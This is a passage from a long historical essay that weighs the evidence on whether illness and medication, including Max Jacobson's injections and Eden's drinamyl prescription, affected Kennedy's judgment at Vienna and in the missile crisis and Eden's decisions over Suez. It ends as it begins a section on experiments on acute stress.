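Kennedy could not safely have stopped taking his medicine. Addison's disease left him short of cortisol and of aldosterone, the hormone that regulates salt. Healio's *All the President's Secrets* (2019) reports that untreated patients are tired, dizzy and weak, and that their mood and personality can change. The disease can also be fatal. In *The Medical Ordeals of JFK* (2002), the historian Robert Dallek describes a 1951 trip to Japan on which Kennedy apparently neglected his steroids. His temperature reached 106°F, and his doctors feared for his life.

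Healthy adrenal glands release extra cortisol under stress, but Kennedy's could not. His doctors therefore raised his cortisone before press conferences and televised speeches to imitate the normal response, though a press conference may not have been stressful enough to require it.

Untreated pain also did harm. Dave Powers, an aide, recalled that pain often made Kennedy tense and irritable with his companions during the 1952 Senate campaign. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, met Kennedy in December 1961 and noted that the president could not sit for long without pain. In Pain News Network's *What Kind of Pain Care Would JFK Get Today?*, a pain specialist argues that Kennedy would never have become president without methadone. Nobody can test that claim, but Kennedy would have been very sick without drugs, so the useful comparison is between his judgment on the doses he took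 and his judgment on the smallest doses that would have kept him well.

### Kennedy's drugs and doctors

A London doctor diagnosed Kennedy's Addison's disease in 1947 and told a friend of his that Kennedy had less than a year to live. Kennedy had also had back trouble since before the war, and surgeons operated on his back in 1944, 1954 and 1955. From May 1955 to October 1957 he spent 45 days in hospital over nine stays, which the public didn't learn about until 2002. During the 1960 campaign his brother Robert denied that he had "an ailment described classically as Addison's disease", which Robert defined as destruction of the adrenal glands by tuberculosis. Most cases have other causes, so the denial did not rule out Addison's disease altogether.

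In 2002 the committee that controlled Kennedy's medical files let Dallek examine them with a doctor, Jeffrey Kelman. The files came largely from Janet Travell, a White House physician who specialized in pain, and cover the last eight years of Kennedy's life. The table combines Dallek's list with the one in Altman and Purdum (2002), *In J.F.K. File, Hidden Illness, Pain and Pills*, and adds the usual mental effects of each group of drugs.

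| Purpose | Drugs | Possible effects on the mind |
|---|---|---|
| Hormone replacement | Cortisone or hydrocortisone, thyroid hormone | Few at the right dose; agitation and poor sleep in excess |
| Pain | Procaine injections, codeine, Demerol, methadone | Procaine mainly numbs the area injected; the others can cause calm and drowsiness |
| Sleep | Tuinal, a mixture of two barbiturates | Grogginess the next day |
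| Anxiety | Meprobamate, Librium | Drowsiness and slower reactions |
| Alertness | Ritalin | Energy, confidence and poor sleep |
| Bowel trouble | Lomotil, trasentine, paregoric, phenobarbital | Drowsiness, since paregoric contains opium and phenobarbital is a barbiturate |
| Weight and strength | Testosterone | Possibly irritability at high doses |
| Infections and allergies | Antibiotics, antihistamines | Antihistamines can cause drowsiness |

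Kennedy did not take all of these at once. Altman and Purdum report as many as eight medications a day, while ABC News' *JFK Took Many Drugs for Secret Health Problems* puts the maximum at 12. The list does not show which drugs he took in a particular week, and this matters most for Ritalin and the opioids.

The clearest case of a drug altering Kennedy's mood was unrelated to a crisis. In December 1962 his wife, Jacqueline, told one of his doctors that the antihistamines he took for food allergies were depressing him. The doctor prescribed one milligram twice a day of Stelazine, an antipsychotic also used for anxiety. Kennedy improved markedly within two days and apparently never needed the drug again.

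Kennedy had so many doctors that they were poorly placed to notice such things. He had an allergist, an endocrinologist, a gastroenterologist, an orthopedist and a urologist, as well as Travell and Admiral George Burkley, another White House physician. Travell's record of his medicines included only those she knew about. She and Burkley also quarreled over treatment. By the autumn of 1961 Burkley believed that her procaine injections were doing more harm than good, and he threatened to go to the president unless she agreed to consult Hans Kraus, an orthopedic surgeon. Kraus told Kennedy that he would become a cripple if he continued the injections and did not exercise.

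McDermott (2016) argues in *The politics of presidential medical care* that politics, through secrecy and rivalry, may have lowered the quality of Kennedy's care, and that the treatment in turn affected his thinking and behavior. She also argues that managing his health took a tremendous amount of time and attention that a healthier president could have given to the country's problems. This second claim is easier to accept than most claims about his drugs because it does not depend on knowing the doses.

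### Max Jacobson

Kennedy's other doctors worried most about Max Jacobson, a German refugee who practiced in Manhattan. Jacobson treated singers, actors and writers with injections of vitamins, steroids, animal tissue and amphetamines, and rarely told patients what was in them. According to HistoryNet, Kennedy first saw him in September 1960, when the presidential campaign had worn him out, and did not see him again until May 1961.

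Dallek told Altman and Purdum that the medical files contain "nothing, nil" about Jacobson, but there is strong evidence from other sources that he treated the president. Jacqueline Kennedy confirmed it to a reporter in 1972. Secret Service records show 34 visits by Jacobson to the White House in 1961 and 1962, and the biographer Laurence Leamer calculated from Jacobson's expense accounts that he spent 36 days with the president between mid-May and mid-October 1961. In November 1961 the endocrinologist Eugene Cohen wrote to Kennedy that the president could not be allowed to accept stimulating injections from "irresponsible doctors like M.J." Kraus said that no president with his finger on the nuclear button should take such things.

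The evidence about what was in the syringes is weaker. Time noted in 1972 that there was no proof that Jacobson had given Kennedy amphetamines. Jacobson did not deny giving them to some patients, but insisted that his doses were lower than those in diet pills. According to Doctor Zebra's *Health and Medical History of President*, Post and Robins still considered the matter unproven in 1993 but thought the evidence "highly suggestive". Dallek now states as fact that Jacobson gave Kennedy amphetamines. HNN's *A Kennedy Biographer Assesses the Dallek Disclosures* reports that Robert Kennedy had vials of Jacobson's medicine tested in June 1962, and some biographies say that the lab found amphetamines and steroids. The president reportedly replied, "I don't care if it's horse piss. It works."

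This evidence makes it very likely that Kennedy sometimes had amphetamine in his blood, but nobody knows how much or on which days. His steroid dose is also uncertain. Healio reports that from about 1950 he took 25 mg of cortisone a day. That is equivalent to about 5 mg of prednisone, far below the 40 mg associated with a greater risk of psychiatric reactions. But if Jacobson was also injecting steroids, the doctors in charge of Kennedy's hormones could not have known his total dose.

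### The Vienna summit, day by day

Kennedy met the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Vienna on June 3 and 4, 1961, less than seven weeks after the failed landing at the Bay of Pigs. The two governments were in dispute over Berlin. American, British and French troops held the western half of the city, which lay deep inside communist East Germany. Much of what writers say about the injections comes from the unpublished memoir of Jacobson, who had good reason to exaggerate his importance to a famous patient.

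| Date | Supported by other evidence | Resting on Jacobson's memoir |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of May | Kennedy hurt his back planting a tree in Ottawa and used crutches in private | An injection at the White House allowed him to walk without crutches |
| Journey and Paris, to June 2 | Travell gave him procaine two or three times a day; Jacobson traveled separately, without her knowledge | Jacobson injected him on the presidential plane and before a meeting with the French president, Charles de Gaulle |
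| June 3, Vienna | Two sessions at the US embassy, with Kennedy in severe pain | Kennedy asked for an injection as Khrushchev was about to arrive |
| June 4, Vienna | Two sessions at the Soviet embassy, the second a private talk that Kennedy requested | HistoryNet's summary of the memoir mentions no injection |

State Department historians wrote the fullest account of the talks themselves, *United States-Soviet Summits in Historical Perspective, 1955-1967*, in 1983. The department's briefing papers had advised Kennedy to leave the Soviet view of the world until the end of the first day. He raised it almost as soon as the pleasantries were over, warning that the two powers might stumble into war through "miscalculation". Khrushchev disliked the word and complained that the Americans wanted the Soviet Union to sit like a schoolboy with its hands on the desk. They then argued about communism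 and revolution.

After lunch they continued with only their interpreters present. Kennedy conceded that he had misjudged the situation in Cuba and that American policy in Laos had not always been wise, and told Khrushchev that the two blocs' power was roughly equal. Khrushchev offered few concessions in return. Afterwards, Kennedy asked two of his Soviet specialists, Llewellyn Thompson and Charles Bohlen, whether talks with Khrushchev were always like this. They told him it was about "par for the course".

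On the second day Khrushchev said that he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany, which in his view would end Western rights in Berlin. Kennedy replied that the Americans were in Berlin by right and that abandoning the city would destroy confidence in every other American commitment. After lunch he asked for another private conversation to make sure Khrushchev had understood. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Khrushchev said that the decision was irrevocable and that he would sign in December if the United States refused an interim agreement. Kennedy answered that it would be a cold winter.

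Kennedy then told the journalist James Reston that the meeting had been the "roughest thing in my life". Reston found him genuinely shaken, but one of Kennedy's aides later maintained that the president had exaggerated on purpose, to prepare the public for higher military spending. Notes published with the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the summit show him calmer on June 6. He told congressional leaders that Khrushchev was very tough but had not been disagreeable. He read to them from the minutes but left out his own remarks about Cuba, which suggests he knew how those would sound. The next day Bohlen told colleagues that the meeting had gone much as expected and that he thought Kennedy's ability had impressed Khrushchev.

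Bohlen had helped prepare the summit and was hardly a neutral judge. He later wrote that Kennedy had made a mistake by letting himself be drawn into a semi-ideological discussion. HistoryNet also reports that Khrushchev called Kennedy weak after returning to Moscow. Kennedy probably did badly on the first day, but he seems to have been firm and clear on the second, when the more important subject came up.

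### Did the injections matter?

*Addicted to Power* (McDermott, 2007) makes the strongest case that medication affected Kennedy's judgment, describing him as "impaired by both illness and addiction". His severe pain makes impairment by illness hard to dispute, but addiction is harder to establish. Glen Hanson, a pharmacologist whom HistoryNet consulted, guessed that Kennedy had some physical dependence. But by Leamer's figures, Jacobson was with Kennedy less than two days a week on average, and he did not always give him an injection. An amphetamine injection wears off within a day. Kennedy may also have had vials to use on his own, in which case the visits would understate his intake, but nobody recorded it.

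In *John F. Kennedy, speed freak?*, Neuroskeptic summarizes David Owen's argument that Kennedy spent long stretches of his presidency on more steroids than he needed, partly because his doctors did not always know what the others were prescribing, and that he also used amphetamines regularly. Owen speculates that this contributed to the Bay of Pigs and to Vienna, and that Kennedy, having cut back, handled the Cuban missile crisis well. But if Jacobson's own chronology is right, Kennedy saw him once in September 1960 and not again until May 1961, so Jacobson's amphetamines cannot explain the Bay of Pigs landing in April. Steroids might still have played a part, but that explanation depends on doses nobody has established.

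Dallek is more cautious. In 2002 he wrote that there was no evidence that Kennedy's physical ailments had played a significant part in his successes or failures. In the biography that followed, he allowed that "we cannot discount" Jacobson's chemicals at Vienna, and suggested that Kennedy may have lost his edge as an injection wore off during the afternoon. Michael Beschloss, another presidential historian, found no evidence that the shots had hampered him.

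The order of events counts against the idea that a drug wearing off explains the first day. Kennedy started the ideological argument at the beginning, soon after the supposed injection, when a stimulant should have been near its strongest. Overconfidence would fit that opening better, since stimulants can make people talkative and sure of themselves, but it is harder to fit with his readiness to admit mistakes. He also had an ordinary reason for starting with ideology. Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, had urged him to confront Khrushchev with the fundamental question of how each side treated revolutions in other countries, and Kennedy appears to have taken that advice over the State Department's.

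Historians disagree about how well Kennedy had prepared. Kempe (2011), in *Berlin 1961*, says he was inadequately prepared, whereas the State Department's historians say he was extremely well prepared and studied the records of Khrushchev's earlier conversations up to the last moment. Both can be right, because he had plenty of advice and some of it was misleading. Most of the Soviet experts expected Khrushchev to be conciliatory. The National Security Archive's *Tommy Thompson, Kremlinologist* (2018) notes that some academics later blamed Thompson, the ambassador in Moscow, for predicting that Khrushchev would discuss Berlin in an atmosphere of "sweetness and light". A healthy president with the same briefings could have been just as surprised.

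Kennedy blamed the Bay of Pigs. He told Reston that Khrushchev must have concluded that anyone young and inexperienced enough to get into that mess, and then not see it through, had no guts. This explanation fits the timing and accounts for both men's behavior. Khrushchev also arrived with his position on Berlin already written in a formal note, which he handed over on the second day. Bohlen thought that delivering its contents was one of the main reasons Khrushchev had agreed to the meeting. So nothing Kennedy said in Vienna, with or without drugs, caused the ultimatum. His performance could still have affected what Khrushchev did afterwards, and Beschloss believes that Khrushchev's low opinion of him contributed to the decision to put missiles in Cuba.

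On the first question of the four-question test, Kennedy probably received an injection before the first session, but its contents are unknown. On the second, amphetamine can certainly impair judgment. The case is weaker on the third question, because Kennedy had never met Khrushchev as president before and there is no summit at which he was healthy to compare with this one. On the fourth, a healthier Kennedy might have avoided the argument about ideology and conceded less, but he would have received the same demand over Berlin. Pain and inexperience are enough to explain his first day, and any amphetamine may have made it a little worse or a little better.

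### October 1962

During the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Kennedy was still taking many drugs: antispasmodics for his bowels, antibiotics for urinary and sinus infections, salt tablets, and increased doses of hydrocortisone and testosterone. Most historians think he decided well, choosing a naval blockade and a negotiated settlement over the air strikes that several advisers wanted. Dallek judged from tape recordings of the meetings that the drugs did not interfere with lucid thought, and that Kennedy might have been unable to function without them.

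Too much else changed between Vienna and the missile crisis for a comparison to isolate the effect of the drugs. Kennedy's back was far better after months of exercise with Kraus, and in April 1962 his doctors had called his general condition excellent. He had 16 more months of experience. During the crisis he also had days to think and advisers to argue with, while in Vienna he had to answer a hostile opponent on the spot. The drugs differed too. Owen thinks Kennedy had cut down on amphetamines by then. HNN says that Jacobson went on seeing him after the tests of June 1962, and some accounts say Jacobson gave him injections during the missile crisis. No record of doses exists to settle the question.

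Even so, Kennedy's performance in October 1962 rules out the simplest version of the argument, that a president on so many drugs could not think clearly. It also supports the view that extra hydrocortisone under stress did a man with Addison's disease more good than harm. Kennedy took an additional 10 mg before he spoke to the country on November 2, equivalent to only about 2.5 mg of prednisone. The crisis is much weaker evidence about stimulants, because nobody knows whether he was using any at the time. If he performed well on little or no amphetamine, a large dose could still have made him perform badly, or the drug could have made no difference in either year.

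In 1962 Kennedy distrusted his generals and demanded proof from them. This skepticism more likely came from the failure of the Bay of Pigs landing than from his illness. The New Statesman has carried an argument that illness improved his judgment, because years of medical mistakes taught him to distrust experts and demand proof. But he had been ill all his life, and in April 1961 he still trusted the experts who assured him that the landing would work.

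A fairer test would compare Kennedy's conduct on days when Jacobson had treated him with his conduct on other days, in similar meetings with similar advisers. Jacobson's White House visits could supply some of the dates. But the best evidence of how Kennedy reasoned comes from a taping system he installed only in the summer of 1962, after Vienna and after the months when Jacobson is known to have seen him most often.

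## Eden at Suez

Anthony Eden, Britain's prime minister from April 1955 to January 1957, was prescribed drinamyl, a pill that combined an amphetamine with a barbiturate. A document by his own physician confirms the prescription, whereas the evidence that John F. Kennedy took amphetamines comes from other people's accounts. Eden also had a recurring infection. In October 1956 he joined a secret plan to attack Egypt that humiliated Britain and ended his premiership. He made several separate decisions over about three months, and his health varied during that time, so the order of events is very important.

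### The crisis

About a quarter of Britain's imports and two-thirds of its oil came through the Suez Canal in 1956, according to Bogdanor's *The Suez Crisis, 1956* (2015). The canal was in Egypt, but a company under British and French control ran it, and British troops had long guarded it. In 1954 Eden, then foreign secretary, agreed to withdraw those troops, hoping to win Egypt's goodwill. About 40 Conservative members of Parliament objected, and the prime minister, Winston Churchill, privately objected too.

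Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt's leader, nationalized the Suez Canal Company on July 26, 1956, a week after the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for a dam at Aswan. The last British troops had left Egypt weeks earlier. Nasser offered to compensate the shareholders, and the British cabinet admitted in private that its legal case was weak. Britain and France prepared an invasion while diplomats looked for a settlement.

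In October Britain and France made a secret plan with Israel. Israel would attack Egypt, and the other two governments would then order both armies to move back from the canal. Egypt could hardly agree to withdraw from its own territory, and its refusal would give British and French troops an excuse to land as peacemakers.

Israel attacked on October 29. British and French paratroops landed on November 5, and the main force arrived by sea the next day. President Eisenhower was furious. His government blocked Britain's access to money from the International Monetary Fund while the pound was under pressure, and refused to replace the oil Britain had lost when Nasser blocked the canal. Britain stopped fighting at midnight on November 6. Its last troops left shortly before Christmas, and Nasser remained in power with more prestige than before.

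### Eden's illness

Surgeons removed Eden's gallbladder on April 12, 1953. By the next day he was leaking bile, possibly because the surgeon had cut right through the duct that carries it from the liver to the intestine. The surgeons Tebala and Nuzzo (2020) trace what followed in *Iatrogenic Biliary Injury during Cholecystectomy*. After a second operation to drain the bile, a surgeon in Boston joined Eden's bile duct directly to his small intestine on June 10. The join gradually narrowed, causing repeated infections of the bile ducts. To control the symptoms, Eden took a barbiturate, an amphetamine and pethidine, the opioid that Kennedy's doctors called Demerol.

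| Date | Eden's health | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 1953 | The operation injures his bile duct; Boston surgeon repairs it | Eden is foreign secretary |
| 1954 | Appears to be recovering | Agrees to withdraw troops from the canal |
| Late 1955 | Fevers return, one of them 102°F | Has been prime minister since April |
| July 26 to 30, 1956 | Already taking drugs and stimulants | Nasser nationalizes the company; the cabinet accepts force as a last resort; Eden tells Eisenhower so on July 27 |
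| August and September | Taking more of both | Conferences in London fail to produce a settlement |
| Early October | In hospital with a fever of 106°F | Britain, France and Egypt negotiate in New York |
| October 14 to 25 | Doses unknown | French envoys bring Eden the plan on October 14; officials sign the secret agreement at Sèvres, near Paris, on October 24 |
| October 29 to November 6 | Doses unknown | Israeli attack, British bombing, landings and ceasefire |
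| From late November | Three weeks' rest in Jamaica | Cabinet arranges the withdrawal |
| January 9, 1957 | Cites his doctors' concern | Resigns |

Eden himself gave the fullest statement about the drugs when he spoke to ministers on January 9, a few hours before he resigned (quoted in Hennessy 1996, *The Colonel and the Drawing Room*). He said that he had been able to lead an active life since 1953 only "with the aid of drugs and stimulants", and that since July he had needed to increase the drugs considerably, and then the stimulants to counteract them. Eden was explaining why he had to go, so he had a motive to stress his poor health, but a politician would be unlikely to invent a growing use of stimulants to do so. He blamed the drugs for harming his "rather precarious inside" and did not suggest that they had affected his judgment.

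### The dispute over the drugs

David Owen found the physician's document in the Eden family archives and announced it in November 2006, on the fiftieth anniversary of the landings. *Eden 'was on purple hearts during Suez crisis'* (Nigel Morris, 2006) quotes Owen's conclusion that Eden "would not have contemplated such an action" if he had been well. Owen added that patients on such drugs very often raise the dose during a bad spell without telling their doctors. Malcolm Lader, a professor of clinical pharmacology, said that people taking drinamyl lose their inhibitions and act out of character. He said larger doses can make them paranoid and, at the extreme, out of touch with reality.

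Drinamyl was a fashionable medicine, and prescriptions for it were common. In theory, its barbiturate would offset the tension caused by its amphetamine, while the amphetamine would offset the barbiturate's depressant effect. *The Use and Misuse of Sedatives and Hypnotic Drugs*, a medical work of the period, called this "paradoxical reasoning" and doubted that such mixtures had any special value.

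The biographer Richard Thorpe, who had seen Eden's medical records, had reached a very different conclusion three years before Owen's announcement. *The shadows of Suez* (Goodhart, 2003) reports that Thorpe produced strong evidence that Eden stayed quite calm and did not depend on drugs. Lord Lexden, the Conservative Party's historian, wrote in The House Magazine (2016) that the records show the story of Eden's dependence on Benzedrine, another amphetamine, to be "totally untrue".

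Most of these claims are compatible. Owen's document shows that a doctor prescribed Eden drinamyl, and Eden himself said he was taking increasing amounts of stimulants. Thorpe and Lexden deny that he was dependent, but a patient can take a stimulant for months, and make worse decisions on it, without becoming dependent. Lexden's denial is also about Benzedrine, not drinamyl. So Eden almost certainly took stimulants during the crisis. Nobody has shown that he was addicted, and the man who read his medical records says he was not. This evidence doesn't establish whether the drugs changed his decisions.

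As with Kennedy, no record of daily doses has emerged. The considerable increase that Eden described could mean a rise from one tablet a day to two or from two to ten. Owen's remark about raising one's own doses is about patients in general. It is also unclear how often Eden took pethidine, or whether he took any before an important meeting. Tebala and Nuzzo write that the drugs "could have" affected his political judgment, which is fair, but they also blame the drugs for more than 3,000 war casualties, which ignores the three governments' own reasons for planning the war.

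### Was he calm?

Thorpe and Lexden have good evidence that Eden stayed composed in public. Opponents shouted "Murderer" at him in the House of Commons, and the uproar forced the first suspension of a sitting since 1924. Guy Millard, one of Eden's private secretaries, said in a 1991 interview with James Sutterlin for a United Nations history project that Eden never lost control of himself in the House. Eden's support in Gallup's polls also rose, from 37% (with 44% opposed) on November 1 and 2 to 53% (with 32% opposed) on November 10 and 11.

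The most dramatic story of a breakdown is doubtful. The Times described Eden bursting into tears at the cabinet meeting of November 4, accusing his colleagues of deserting him and going upstairs to compose himself. In a letter to the newspaper, Lexden cited the diary of Eden's wife, Clarissa, who wrote that Eden took three senior ministers aside and said he would have to resign if they would not go on supporting him. R. A. Butler, one of the three, answered that nobody else could form a government. Butler wrote in his 1971 memoirs that Eden went upstairs to consider his position, but he did not mention tears. Eden disputed Butler's account, and nobody else present supported it.

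But a calm person can still judge badly. In the trial by Bowman and colleagues, volunteers on stimulants worked harder but found slightly worse answers. Eden's steadiness in the Commons makes it unlikely that he was paranoid or out of touch with reality, as Lader said people on large doses can be. It is much weaker evidence against a smaller effect, such as overconfidence in a bad plan.

### Had he changed?

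People who worked closely with Eden disagreed about how much his illness mattered. Robert Carr, Eden's former parliamentary private secretary (an MP who acts as a minister's aide), told Hennessy that Eden was "never the same man" after the 1953 operation. When Eden appointed Carr a junior minister ten months before the crisis, Carr had to go to his bedroom, where Eden was lying with a temperature of 102°F.

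Millard agreed that the strain on an already sick man was enormous, and thought it might have made Eden more sensitive to criticism. But he doubted that "things would have been changed very much" if Eden had been in full health. Millard is a better witness than Carr for October 1956, because he was working beside Eden then and Carr had moved to another job. But Millard was also one of the few people who knew the secret, which gave him a reason to remember the policy as rational. Donald Logan, an assistant to the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Sutterlin two days after Millard's interview that he doubted Lloyd had realized Eden was sick. Logan had a similar reason to remember the policy as rational, because he had helped to negotiate the secret agreement.

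Eden's temper is poor evidence of a drug effect, since he was famous for it long before Suez. Harold Macmillan, who was foreign secretary for most of 1955, complained that Eden sent him as many as 20 notes a day. Lloyd, who succeeded Macmillan, received about 30 telephone calls from Eden over that year's Christmas weekend. Cook (2021) notes that Sidney Aster's sympathetic 1976 biography hinted at Eden's temper, vanity and indecision, and linked his manner to a violent father and his experiences in war. Many of the anecdotes date from after the operation, so they do not show how he behaved when he was well. But he was already shouting at colleagues and contacting them constantly before Suez, so drinamyl need not explain the same behaviour in 1956.

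Eden's diplomacy is a more useful standard, and it does not fit the idea that the operation ruined him. His most successful year as foreign secretary was 1954, after all three operations. That year he helped settle disputes over Iranian oil and the city of Trieste, and founded a new defense organization for Western Europe. If illness damaged his judgment, it must have done so later, with the fevers and heavier drug use.

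Eden's hatred of Nasser also started before the doses rose. On March 1, 1956, the king of Jordan dismissed the British general who commanded his army, and Eden believed that Nasser was behind it. Anthony Nutting, a junior minister who later resigned over Suez, recalled Eden screaming down the telephone that he wanted Nasser "destroyed" and did not care if anarchy followed in Egypt. Nutting told Hennessy this 30 years later and had opposed the policy, so the exact words may be unreliable. Eden's fevers had returned by then, and a sick man may lose his temper sooner. But he also had ordinary reasons to be angry. Millard said that Nasser had given Eden a kind of assurance in 1955 that Egypt would tone down its radio propaganda against Britain, and that the propaganda then grew worse. Eden had also staked his reputation on the 1954 agreement, which his party's right wing had called appeasement.

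### July: readiness to use force

The case that illness shaped Eden's decisions is weakest for the first one, to use force if necessary. Hennessy quotes the cabinet minutes of July 27, the day after the nationalization, in which ministers agreed to use force as a last resort, alone if necessary. That day Eden wrote to Eisenhower that he and his colleagues were convinced they must be ready "to use force to bring Nasser to his senses", according to Open Book Publishers' *Suez*. Three days later a smaller group of ministers, the Egypt Committee, decided that their immediate aim was to bring down Nasser's government.

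When the crisis began, Eden's October fever was still more than two months away. He was already taking drugs and stimulants, but by his own account he increased them because of the crisis, so the increase cannot explain how he reacted on its first day. Healthy people reacted in much the same way. Hugh Gaitskell, the Labour opposition leader, compared Nasser's behavior to that of Hitler and Mussolini, although he thought only the United Nations could authorize force. The minister Alan Lennox-Boyd was still alarmed a month later, when he wrote to Eden that if Nasser won, or even appeared to win, Britain might as well go out of business as a country.

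Bogdanor believes the July decisions were only contingency plans, and the cabinet would have had to meet again before going to war. He admits that most historians disagree. If he is right, there is even less reason to attribute the decisions to illness, since a government that depends on a waterway for its oil would normally make such plans.

### October: the secret agreement

The timing makes an effect of illness much more plausible in October. Eden had just had a fever of 106°F, high enough to cause delirium while it lasted, and had been taking more drugs for over two months. On October 14 two French envoys, Albert Gazier and General Maurice Challe, came to Chequers, the prime minister's country house, and proposed the plan involving Israel.

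Diplomacy seemed to be making progress when Eden called Lloyd home. In New York, Lloyd and the Egyptian and French foreign ministers had agreed on six principles for running the canal, though not on how to enforce them, and Eisenhower had announced that "a very great crisis" was behind them. Logan said that Lloyd hoped for another meeting in Geneva at the end of October and thought he could get further in a day or two. Lloyd's preference for more talks suggests that a healthy prime minister might have waited.

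Millard, who was at Chequers that day, said the plan took Eden completely by surprise. But it shocked Eden less than it shocked Nutting, because the invasion force was ready. Eden also had other reasons to hurry. The government had requisitioned ships, called up reservists and loaded tanks, and it could not keep them waiting much longer. Winter weather would soon make a landing harder. The Conservative conference had also just demanded international control of the canal, in terms that left little room for compromise. The French plan gave Eden the excuse to attack that he had lacked.

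Eden did not behave as if he had lost his inhibitions. By Millard's account, he did not accept the plan at the meeting but waited for Lloyd, went with him to Paris on October 16 and consulted senior colleagues. On the morning of October 24 he summoned Patrick Dean, a Foreign Office official who knew nothing of the plan, and sent him to Sèvres with Logan. Dean was to tell the Israelis that Britain would join in only if their attack seriously threatened the canal, and Eden repeated this condition over and over.

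Eden made one striking mistake when he failed to tell Dean not to sign anything, either because he forgot or because he assumed he did not need to. When Dean and Logan returned with a signed record of the plan, Eden was horrified. He sent them back to Paris the next day to have the other copies destroyed. French officials kept them in a locked reception room for hours, then refused to destroy theirs. The Israelis had already taken their copy home. Eden's lapse could be a sign of exhaustion or of drugs, but it could also have come from giving hurried oral instructions to a man who had heard of the plan only that morning.

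The plan had serious flaws. Few people were likely to believe that Britain and France were neutral peacemakers. The fleet could not leave Malta until Egypt had rejected the ultimatum, so the main landing came a week after the Israeli attack, which gave opponents plenty of time to organize. No one had worked out who would govern Egypt if Nasser fell. The narrowing effect of illness on Eden's attention may not explain this last omission, because Millard was still defending it when Sutterlin asked him about it in 1991, saying that "one step at a time was enough for us".

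The way Eden took advice deteriorated. According to Logan, he turned away from the Foreign Office as its advice grew more cautious, and relied increasingly on people who would follow his line. Most ambassadors learned nothing of the plan. But Eden began narrowing his circle of advisers soon after the nationalization, well before the October fever, and Logan added that he had always liked working with a small group of people he felt close to.

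Illness may therefore have made Eden more willing to accept a bad plan in October, or less able to see its flaws. Accepting the plan is the decision of his that illness most likely influenced during the crisis. But Owen's claim that a healthy Eden would not have contemplated such an action is too strong, because others had already contemplated it.

### Misreading Washington

Eden's most damaging error was to believe that Eisenhower would tolerate the invasion. He kept the plan secret from the Americans after his October fever, but he had held that belief before he had the fever. Eisenhower had written to him on July 31 that Britain must explore every diplomatic route before using force, and Roger Makins, the British ambassador in Washington, repeatedly warned London not to ignore the president's view. Eden had known Eisenhower during the Second World War and thought he could persuade him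 when the time came.

Macmillan, then chancellor of the exchequer, made the same mistake and arguably a worse one. When he met Eisenhower for half an hour in September, the president did not mention Suez. Macmillan took the silence for consent and told the cabinet that "Ike will lie doggo", meaning keep quiet. The Treasury had warned Macmillan on September 7 that the pound would need American support during any military action, but he did not pass the warning on to Eden. Macmillan later served as prime minister for more than six years, so it is hard to attribute the misjudgment they shared to Eden's bile duct trouble or his medication.

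American signals were confusing as well. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, wanted Nasser gone and sometimes implied that the United States might accept force if talks failed. Eisenhower consistently opposed force but never said what he would do if Britain used it. Bogdanor reports that on November 3 a senior CIA official told London that the Americans would back an invasion if it was quick, and that Dulles later asked Lloyd why the British had stopped. Neither man spoke for the president, but their remarks suggest that it was unwise but not delusional to hope the Americans would acquiesce. Lexden goes further and maintains that Eden kept Eisenhower informed "at every stage". That is true of Britain's readiness to use force, but it can't be true of the agreement at Sèvres, which Eden tried to hide from almost everyone.

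### Colleagues and allies

The main argument against blaming Eden's illness is that healthy ministers agreed with him. Many of them later said that they had not known about the plan, but the cabinet minutes make that hard to believe. On October 23 ministers heard about secret conversations with Israeli representatives in Paris. Two days later Eden told them that Israel was preparing to attack after all, and that Britain might be accused of collusion if it intervened. Hennessy concludes that any minister who remained deceived was largely deceiving himself.

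The biographer Robert Shepherd argues that Eden misled the cabinet by presenting an agreed plan as a mere possibility. Eden did not tell the full cabinet about the signed document, so ministers approved the plan without knowing its details and could not really judge it. The inner group's views are better evidence of how ministers judged the plan, because its members knew more. Bogdanor says that Macmillan was the first to suggest working with Israel, pressed Eden to use force and threatened to resign if he did not. *Cabinet Government and the 1956 Suez Crisis*, a university thesis, finds that many of Eden's senior colleagues took part in the collusion and that the parliamentary party would have supported the policy however the government had reached it.

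Some of this support came from deference. Lloyd had doubts about force but was in awe of Eden. Butler and Walter Monckton, the defense minister, had doubts almost from the beginning, but neither stopped the policy. The Spectator called many of Eden's colleagues "spineless". Macmillan's support is harder to attribute to deference, since he was Eden's rival and was urging him on.

France's prime minister, Guy Mollet, and foreign minister, Christian Pineau, were not under Eden's authority, and their envoys brought him the plan. So a leader did not have to be feverish or medicated to find it attractive. But France was fighting a rebellion in Algeria that it believed Nasser was helping, and it relied less than Britain on a close friendship with the United States. The plan could therefore have been reckless for Britain even if it made sense for France, and a healthy British prime minister might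 have seen the difference.

The events of November 6 strengthen the case for collective responsibility. Eden wanted to go on until British troops held the whole canal. Macmillan, faced with American pressure on oil and the pound, now threatened to resign unless the fighting stopped, and the cabinet would not support Eden. Ministers could evidently overrule a sick prime minister once they wanted to, and in October they had not wanted to.

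### After the ceasefire

Eden's health collapsed once the fighting was over, and in late November he left for Jamaica. *In Sickness and in Power*, by the historian Adrian Smith in the New Statesman, describes how the cabinet managed without him for three weeks, arranging the withdrawal and repairing relations with Washington. Butler was nominally in charge, but Macmillan became dominant. Ministers removed the defiant and anti-American passages from the statement Eden planned to make on his return.

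If illness had distorted Eden's judgment, rest might have improved it, and there is one sign that it did. In late December he wrote a private paper for three colleagues in which he questioned the value of some of Britain's overseas bases and wondered whether the country should work "more closely with Europe". Hennessy sees this as Eden regaining some perspective. But on December 20 Eden had falsely told the Commons that there had been no foreknowledge of Israel's attack. He was also still unwell. Time's *The Chosen Leader* describes him toying with a pencil in "fluttering fingers" as he told the cabinet on January 9 that he was resigning. The defeat alone could have changed his mind about Britain's position in the world, whether or not his weeks in Jamaica had improved his judgment.

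## What experiments show about acute stress and sleep loss

Strain like Eden's at Suez affects healthy leaders too. It is easier to study than a stroke or a damaged bile duct because researchers can put some volunteers under stress, leave others alone and compare how well they think. On average, acute stress makes people slightly worse at holding information in mind, and can lead them to choose before they have looked at all their options. The common belief that it makes people reckless or short-sighted has much less support.

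### The body's response

Acute stress is the response of body and mind, over minutes to hours, to a threat that seems hard to control. The sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, triggers the release of adrenaline and noradrenaline into the blood within seconds, and the heart beats faster. These hormones do not enter the brain from the blood, but Mikneviciute, Ballhausen and colleagues (2022), in *Does older adults' cognition particularly suffer from stress?*, explain that the hormones can still influence the brain through the vagus nerve, which connects it to the internal organs.

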